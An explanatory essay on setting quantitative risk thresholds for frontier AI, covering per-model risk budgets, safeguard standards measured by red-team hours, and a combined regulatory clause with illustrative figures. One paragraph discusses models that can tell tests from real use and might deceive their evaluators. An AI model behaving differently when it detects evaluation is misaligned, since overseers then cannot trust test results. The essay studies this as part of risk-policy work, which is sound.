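They chose "halfway" to leave a safety margin, especially for models with published weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. But the 25-point line is not very cautious if attempts are common. With ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per successful attack, a model just below the line with no safeguards would add almost 25,000 expected deaths a year.

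Raman and colleagues also offer, with less confidence, a figure for models that might deceive their evaluators. They suggest that a developer should stop scaling up such a model once it can tell tests from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that the model is safe. Needham and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro imply that it could already do better than that in 2025. A threshold based on a capability can thus be out of date within months.

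*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a risk tolerance set by a regulator or, for now, the developer. An example is at most a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A risk model then links the tolerance to two measurable indicators, one of danger and one of how well the safeguards work. Any two of these three values determine the third. In the paper's fictional example, if a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer can't reach that level, development stops.

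The tolerance works as a budget, so a developer that wants a better coding model can accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from something else. This makes the trade-offs visible, but a developer could also use the whole budget on the danger that earns it the most money.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a much stricter figure in its sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch treats a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least 1 in 10 million. It is meant only to show what a safety case looks like, but the probability is a million times lower than the 10% for critical infrastructure, and the difference in harm alone hardly explains the gap.

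### What a 2026 attempt at common thresholds found

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive minimum thresholds that could apply to every company. For cyberattacks, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, and subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if the developer publishes the weights.

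On their assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut exposure to:

1 / 68 = 1.5% of the level under public access

They present these figures as illustrations because they chose most of the inputs themselves. Their trigger for stronger safeguards applies when a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget, regardless of the dollar figures. Two models had done so by April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

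Anterola and colleagues apply the trigger only when the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, to avoid reacting to one lucky run. But with the interval they use, any success meets this condition, and one success in ten gives a lower end of about 0.25%. To discount a single success, the rule would need to require more successes or a lower end of, say, 2%. The rule can also err in the other direction, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

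They describe what a threshold for biological weapons would need, but do not offer a working one. Such a threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the estimated uplift reached, for example, a doubling of the attacker's chance of success, and if the uplift affected the stages that now stop most attackers, such as obtaining, preparing and spreading the agent. Nobody has published suitable estimates for these stages, and too few attacks have occurred to test such estimates.

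The same model can pass or fail depending on whether a threshold measures uplift as a ratio or in percentage points. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of success from 1% to 20%. That is a twentyfold increase, but only 19 percentage points, so the model stays under the 25-point threshold. Another model might raise the chance from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, which more than doubles it but hardly matters.

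For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues gave up on estimating harm and instead set a threshold for the rate of progress: five times the usual rate for at least three months. Three months at that rate would put the field 12 months ahead of its trend. Anthropic's test, a year of progress at twice the usual rate, would produce the same lead.

### A limit for one model

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that thresholds become more specific as they combine more elements. A full clause needs at least eight: the harm, the baseline, the unit it applies to, the period, the estimate, the verifier, the consequence of a breach and the revision date. The illustrative drafts below use invented figures. They concern a developer that wants to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, in an imagined industry of ten developers with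 four models each.

Suppose society accepts a total of 1 in 10,000 as the added yearly chance that AI models enable a biological attack killing 1,000 or more people. Divided equally among 40 models, each gets:

1/10,000 ÷ 40 = 2.5 in a million

> *Illustrative limit.* A developer may not release or continue to offer a model that adds more than 2.5 in a million to the yearly probability of a deliberate biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people. The baseline is a world with only the tools of 2021. The developer must use the mean estimate for the model with its safeguards and planned form of release. An assessor appointed by the regulator checks the estimate before release and every six months afterwards. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the developer must withhold or withdraw the model until the assessor confirms that the risk is low enough. The regulator reviews the limit every three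 years.

OpenAI already uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its lower biological threshold. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from moving with each new release. The per-model budget is 25 times as high as the figure in the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The model in the earlier worked estimate, which would enable about one attack every hundred years, would still exceed this budget by a factor of 4,000.

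Now suppose the test model has a central estimate of 0.8 in a million, and the true figure could be nine times higher or lower. With the same kind of distribution as in that estimate, the results are:

| Estimate | Added yearly probability | Limit of 2.5 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.8 in a million | passes |
| Mean | 2.0 in a million | passes |
| 95th percentile | 7.2 in a million | fails |

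Raman and colleagues let developers test either the mean or the upper end of the confidence interval, and want a larger study if the interval overlaps the threshold. The mean is more practical for a budget shared among models, because means can be added and 95th percentiles generally cannot. If all 40 models had to pass at the 95th percentile, and their estimates were as uncertain as this one, their means could be no higher than about 0.7 in a million, and together they would use only about a quarter of the budget. A regulator may want that extra caution, but should choose it openly, not as a side effect of choosing a statistic.

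The budget also depends on how many models there are. If the industry grows to 80 models and each keeps its share, the total permitted risk doubles. If the regulator halves the shares instead, the test model becomes unlawful even though it has not changed. A developer could also split one model into two specialised versions to get two shares, unless the regulator counts closely related versions as a single model.

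### A goal for each developer

The goal can be stricter than the limit because missing it does not stop a release. This draft applies to all of a developer's models together, so a developer gains nothing by splitting one model into several.

> *Illustrative goal.* By the end of 2028, the models a developer offers should together add no more than 3 in a million to the yearly probability of a deliberate biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people. By the end of 2030, they should add no more than 1 in a million. The increase is measured against the tools of 2021, using the mean estimate. Each year the developer publishes its estimate after the regulator's assessor has checked it. If the method changes, the developer recalculates its estimates for earlier years. A developer that misses a target must publish its reasons and a dated plan within 90 days. Only failing to publish them is a breach.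 The regulator sets new targets in 2030.

Under the limit, a developer with four models may add a risk of at most 10 in a million, so the 2030 goal of 1 in a million is ten times stricter. A developer with four copies of the test model would be at 8 in a million and would have to explain how it will reduce that to 3 and then to 1. Because it must recalculate earlier years, it can't report a lower estimate as progress when the drop comes only from a more favourable method.

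Like the NRC's health objectives, this goal depends on a calculation that few outsiders can follow. A developer can comply with it by explaining every year that biological risk is hard to estimate.

### A technology standard for safeguards

The remaining draft does not require anyone to estimate the chance of an attack. An independent laboratory measures how long the same skilled team needs to find a reusable way past each developer's safeguards. In the invented industry, the three best developers withstand the team for 200, 140 and 80 hours, so the standard is:

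(200 + 140 + 80) / 3 = 140 hours

> *Illustrative technology standard.* A model's safeguards must withstand attempts to obtain help with a biological weapon for at least as long as the average for the three best developers. Every year, an independent laboratory appointed by the regulator makes 20 attempts on each model, and the comparison uses the median time. A developer whose model falls short must restrict it to users whose identity the developer has verified, and must withdraw it if it still falls short after six months. The regulator recalculates the standard every year but never lowers it.

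This borrows the American best-performer calculation for toxic air pollution, but AI has far fewer companies. With ten developers, the best 12% would be about one company, and everyone would have to match its safeguards at once. The American rule for small industries uses the best five, which would be half of these ten developers. Using the best three is a compromise between these two approaches. If mergers left only four developers, the regulator could also count safeguards from specialist security companies and university laboratories, provided those safeguards worked at full scale in the same test.

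Secrecy is a harder problem, because publishing the details of a good safeguard can help people get around it. The laboratory can publish how long each safeguard withstood attack without describing how it works. A developer that falls short might still not know how to improve, so the regulator could arrange for developers to share or license methods confidentially.

The leading developers could also collude to hold back better safeguards, which would keep the standard low and save every developer money. The rule against lowering the standard would not prevent this, because the standard would simply stay where it is. Counting safeguards from outside companies would help too, because companies that sell safeguards want the standard to rise. Competition authorities would have to punish an explicit agreement, but they might struggle to prove a tacit one.

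Even honest best practice may be poor. The invented standard of 140 hours is three and a half weeks of work for one person, and a determined group could easily put that in. Raman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people could circumvent virtually all safeguards, and therefore recommended that some thresholds ignore safeguards and consider only what the model can do. A fixed minimum of, for example, 500 hours would stop weak practice from becoming the standard, but it would act as a ban if no developer could reach it.

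### How the drafts cope with the same four events

Suppose the safeguards on the test model stop 95% of the groups that try to misuse it, and they withstand the laboratory's team for 140 hours, so the model just meets the technology standard.

| Event | Limit | Goal | Technology standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new version gives attackers three times as much help | mean rises to 6 in a million; no release until safeguards improve | larger shortfall to explain | no change |
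| A rival releases a similar model with hardly any safeguards | rival breaches it; other developers may gain room to relax | rival must explain | rival breaches it; requirement for others stays the same |
| The developer publishes the weights | forbidden in advance, because the mean would be 40 in a million | explanation afterwards | forbidden, even for a harmless model |
| A trial shows that the released model helps twice as much as assumed | mean rises to 4 in a million; developer must withdraw the model | larger shortfall to explain | no change |

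The technology standard doesn't account for the capability jump or the new evidence, because neither changes how long the safeguards hold. EPA's technology standard for ethylene oxide sterilizers had the same problem with new evidence. The limit accounts for both events, but it covers a capability jump only if the developer has the new version assessed before release, which a company might avoid by calling it a minor update. To bring the new version back under the limit, the developer would have to reduce the share of groups that get past its safeguards from 5% to about 2%.

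A rival's unsafe release exposes a less obvious flaw in the limit. If half of the groups switch to the rival's model because it refuses less, the mean estimate for the careful developer's model falls from 2 to 1 in a million. That developer could then let 12.5% of the remaining groups through instead of 5% and still comply:

1 × 12.5 / 5 = 2.5 in a million

The fixed baseline does not prevent this, because what changes is the number of people who use the model for attacks. The regulator could require developers to assume a fixed number of attackers, or set a separate minimum for safeguards. The technology standard avoids this flaw, since a bad rival does not affect the average of the best three.

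Publishing the weights lets users remove the safeguards, so the share of groups that get through rises from 5% to 100% and the mean rises twentyfold. The limit can prevent this only before publication, because afterwards the developer can't recall the copies and an order to withdraw the model achieves little. The goal is weakest here, because an explanation does nothing about permanent access. The technology standard is too strict, because users can remove the safeguards from any openly published model, so even one with no useful information about pathogens would fail.

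### A combined clause

A combined clause can use each form where it works best. This draft is also an illustration with invented figures.

> *Illustrative combined clause*
>
> 1. *Trigger.* The duties below apply to a model unless a trial without its safeguards shows, with 95% confidence, that it raises novices' success in harmless substitute tasks by less than 10 percentage points over the tools of 2021. If experts could gain dangerous new abilities from the model, the duties apply whatever the trial shows.
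> 2. *Safeguard floor.* The model's safeguards must meet the technology standard. No action by a competitor lowers it.
> 3. *Risk ceiling.* The developer may not release or continue to offer the model if, on the mean estimate, it adds more than 2.5 in a million to the yearly probability of a deliberate biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people. If only the 95th percentile exceeds this figure, the developer may offer the model to verified users for up to a year while it gathers better evidence. Before publishing weights, the developer must meet the ceiling at the 95th percentile without counting any safeguards.
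> 4. *Duty to improve.* Below the ceiling, the developer must still add any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents, and report each year on its progress towards the goal.
> 5. *Checks and review.* The regulator's assessor checks every estimate and test before release and every six months afterwards. The regulator may reopen any decision on significant new evidence. A developer that breaches the floor or the ceiling must restrict access within three days and withdraw the model if the assessor does not confirm a remedy within 30 days. The regulator updates the floor yearly and reviews the other figures every three years.

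Existing methods can at least test whether a model reaches the trigger. The interval from the trial with 153 novices ended at roughly 6 points in favour of AI, so a trial of that size can rule out a rise of 10. Each new model would need its own trial. Trials are slow, but a delay does not help the developer, because the duties apply until a trial shows that they are unnecessary. Developers can openly release the weights of models that clearly fall below the trigger, which the technology standard alone would have forbidden.

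The test model would have to meet the duties in full. It passes the floor at 140 hours and the ceiling on the mean, but its 95th percentile is 7.2 in a million, so its developer may offer it only to verified users. If verification cut exposure to 30% of the level under public access, the 95th percentile would fall to about 2.2 in a million, below the ceiling. The 30% figure would need evidence, and Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would have to examine, including how often false identities get through and how often criminals take over genuine accounts.

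Of the four events, the ceiling covers the more capable version and the new evidence, while the floor stops the careful developer from relaxing when a rival behaves badly. The explicit power to reopen decisions avoids a dispute like the one over whether EPA may review a toxic pollutant's risk twice. But the clause does not bind a developer in another country, and it can't undo a publication. In those cases, protection would have to come from outside the AI industry, for example from companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

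### What the duty to improve is worth in money

The "grossly disproportionate" test gives a surprising result when the harm is very rare. Suppose an attack kills exactly 1,000 people, and use the British value of about £1.8 million per death averted. Removing the test model's entire mean risk would be worth:

2/1,000,000 × 1,000 × £1,800,000 = £3,600 per year

Even with a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to spend only £36,000 a year. Almost no serious safeguard is that cheap, so the duty would add almost nothing to the floor and the ceiling. But that figure assumes 1,000 deaths, the smallest event the clause covers. If a successful attack killed a million people on average, the same reduction would be worth £3.6 million a year, or £36 million with the factor of ten.

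The opposite problem arises if developers count human extinction. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains, even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite. No cost would then be disproportionate, and the duty would never end. The regulator must therefore set the range of deaths that developers consider and how to weight the largest events. Otherwise each developer could choose the range that gave the answer it wanted.

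### Would the numbers give false assurance?

Nobody can confirm by observation that a model adds 2 in a million, rather than 20 in a million, to the yearly chance of a biological attack. A regulator that certified the lower figure might make people feel safer without making them safer. Buhl and colleagues report the same criticism of safety cases in other industries, where critics say a good safety case is very difficult to write or review. The criticism is particularly strong for biological weapons, because Anterola and colleagues tried to find a numerical threshold and concluded that the evidence was too limited.

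Campos and colleagues point out that a developer implicitly decides how much risk to accept whenever it chooses its safeguards, even if it refuses to state a number, and outsiders mostly can't tell what it decided. If the developer publishes an estimate, critics can dispute a particular input, such as the assumed number of attackers. They have much less to dispute in a phrase like "sufficiently minimize the risk".

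The combined clause also limits the damage a bad estimate can do. A high estimate can stop a release, but the floor on safeguards applies however low the estimate is. If the true risk of the test model were 20 in a million, its developer would still have to match the best safeguards in the industry. But the assurance would be partly false, because the model's risk would be eight times its ceiling without anyone knowing. The assessor should therefore publish the range and the assumptions that matter most, not just that the model passed.

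### Would a ceiling halt useful models?

The limit in these drafts might be too strict for some AI models to meet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's estimate of the yearly chance of a very deadly human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 0.4% with AI that matched top virologists, even with better safeguards and DNA screening. That increase of 1 in 1,000 is ten times the whole budget assumed for 40 models. Anyone who accepts both the experts' estimates and the budget would have to keep such models off the market or restrict them severely.

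That result does not show whether the budget is too strict or the models too dangerous. Developers can fairly point out that the same models may help scientists develop vaccines and detect outbreaks early. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit justifies an intolerable risk, but want regulators to explain how to weigh benefits against risks below that level. A reasonable compromise would let a developer subtract any reduction in the same harm, such as deaths prevented by faster vaccines, if it proved the reduction to the same standard as the risk. It could not subtract general economic benefits, because those go largely to the developer and its customers while everyone bears the risk of an epidemic.

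A ceiling need not mean a complete halt, because the combined clause lets a developer with an uncertain estimate serve verified users such as hospitals and research laboratories. For a model whose mean estimate is too high, a government could also allow a temporary exception with published reasons and an end date. The Dutch rules for hazardous sites allow temporary exceptions of up to three years. But a developer that expects an exception has less reason to build the safeguards that would make it unnecessary, so the government would have to show early that it was willing to refuse exceptions.
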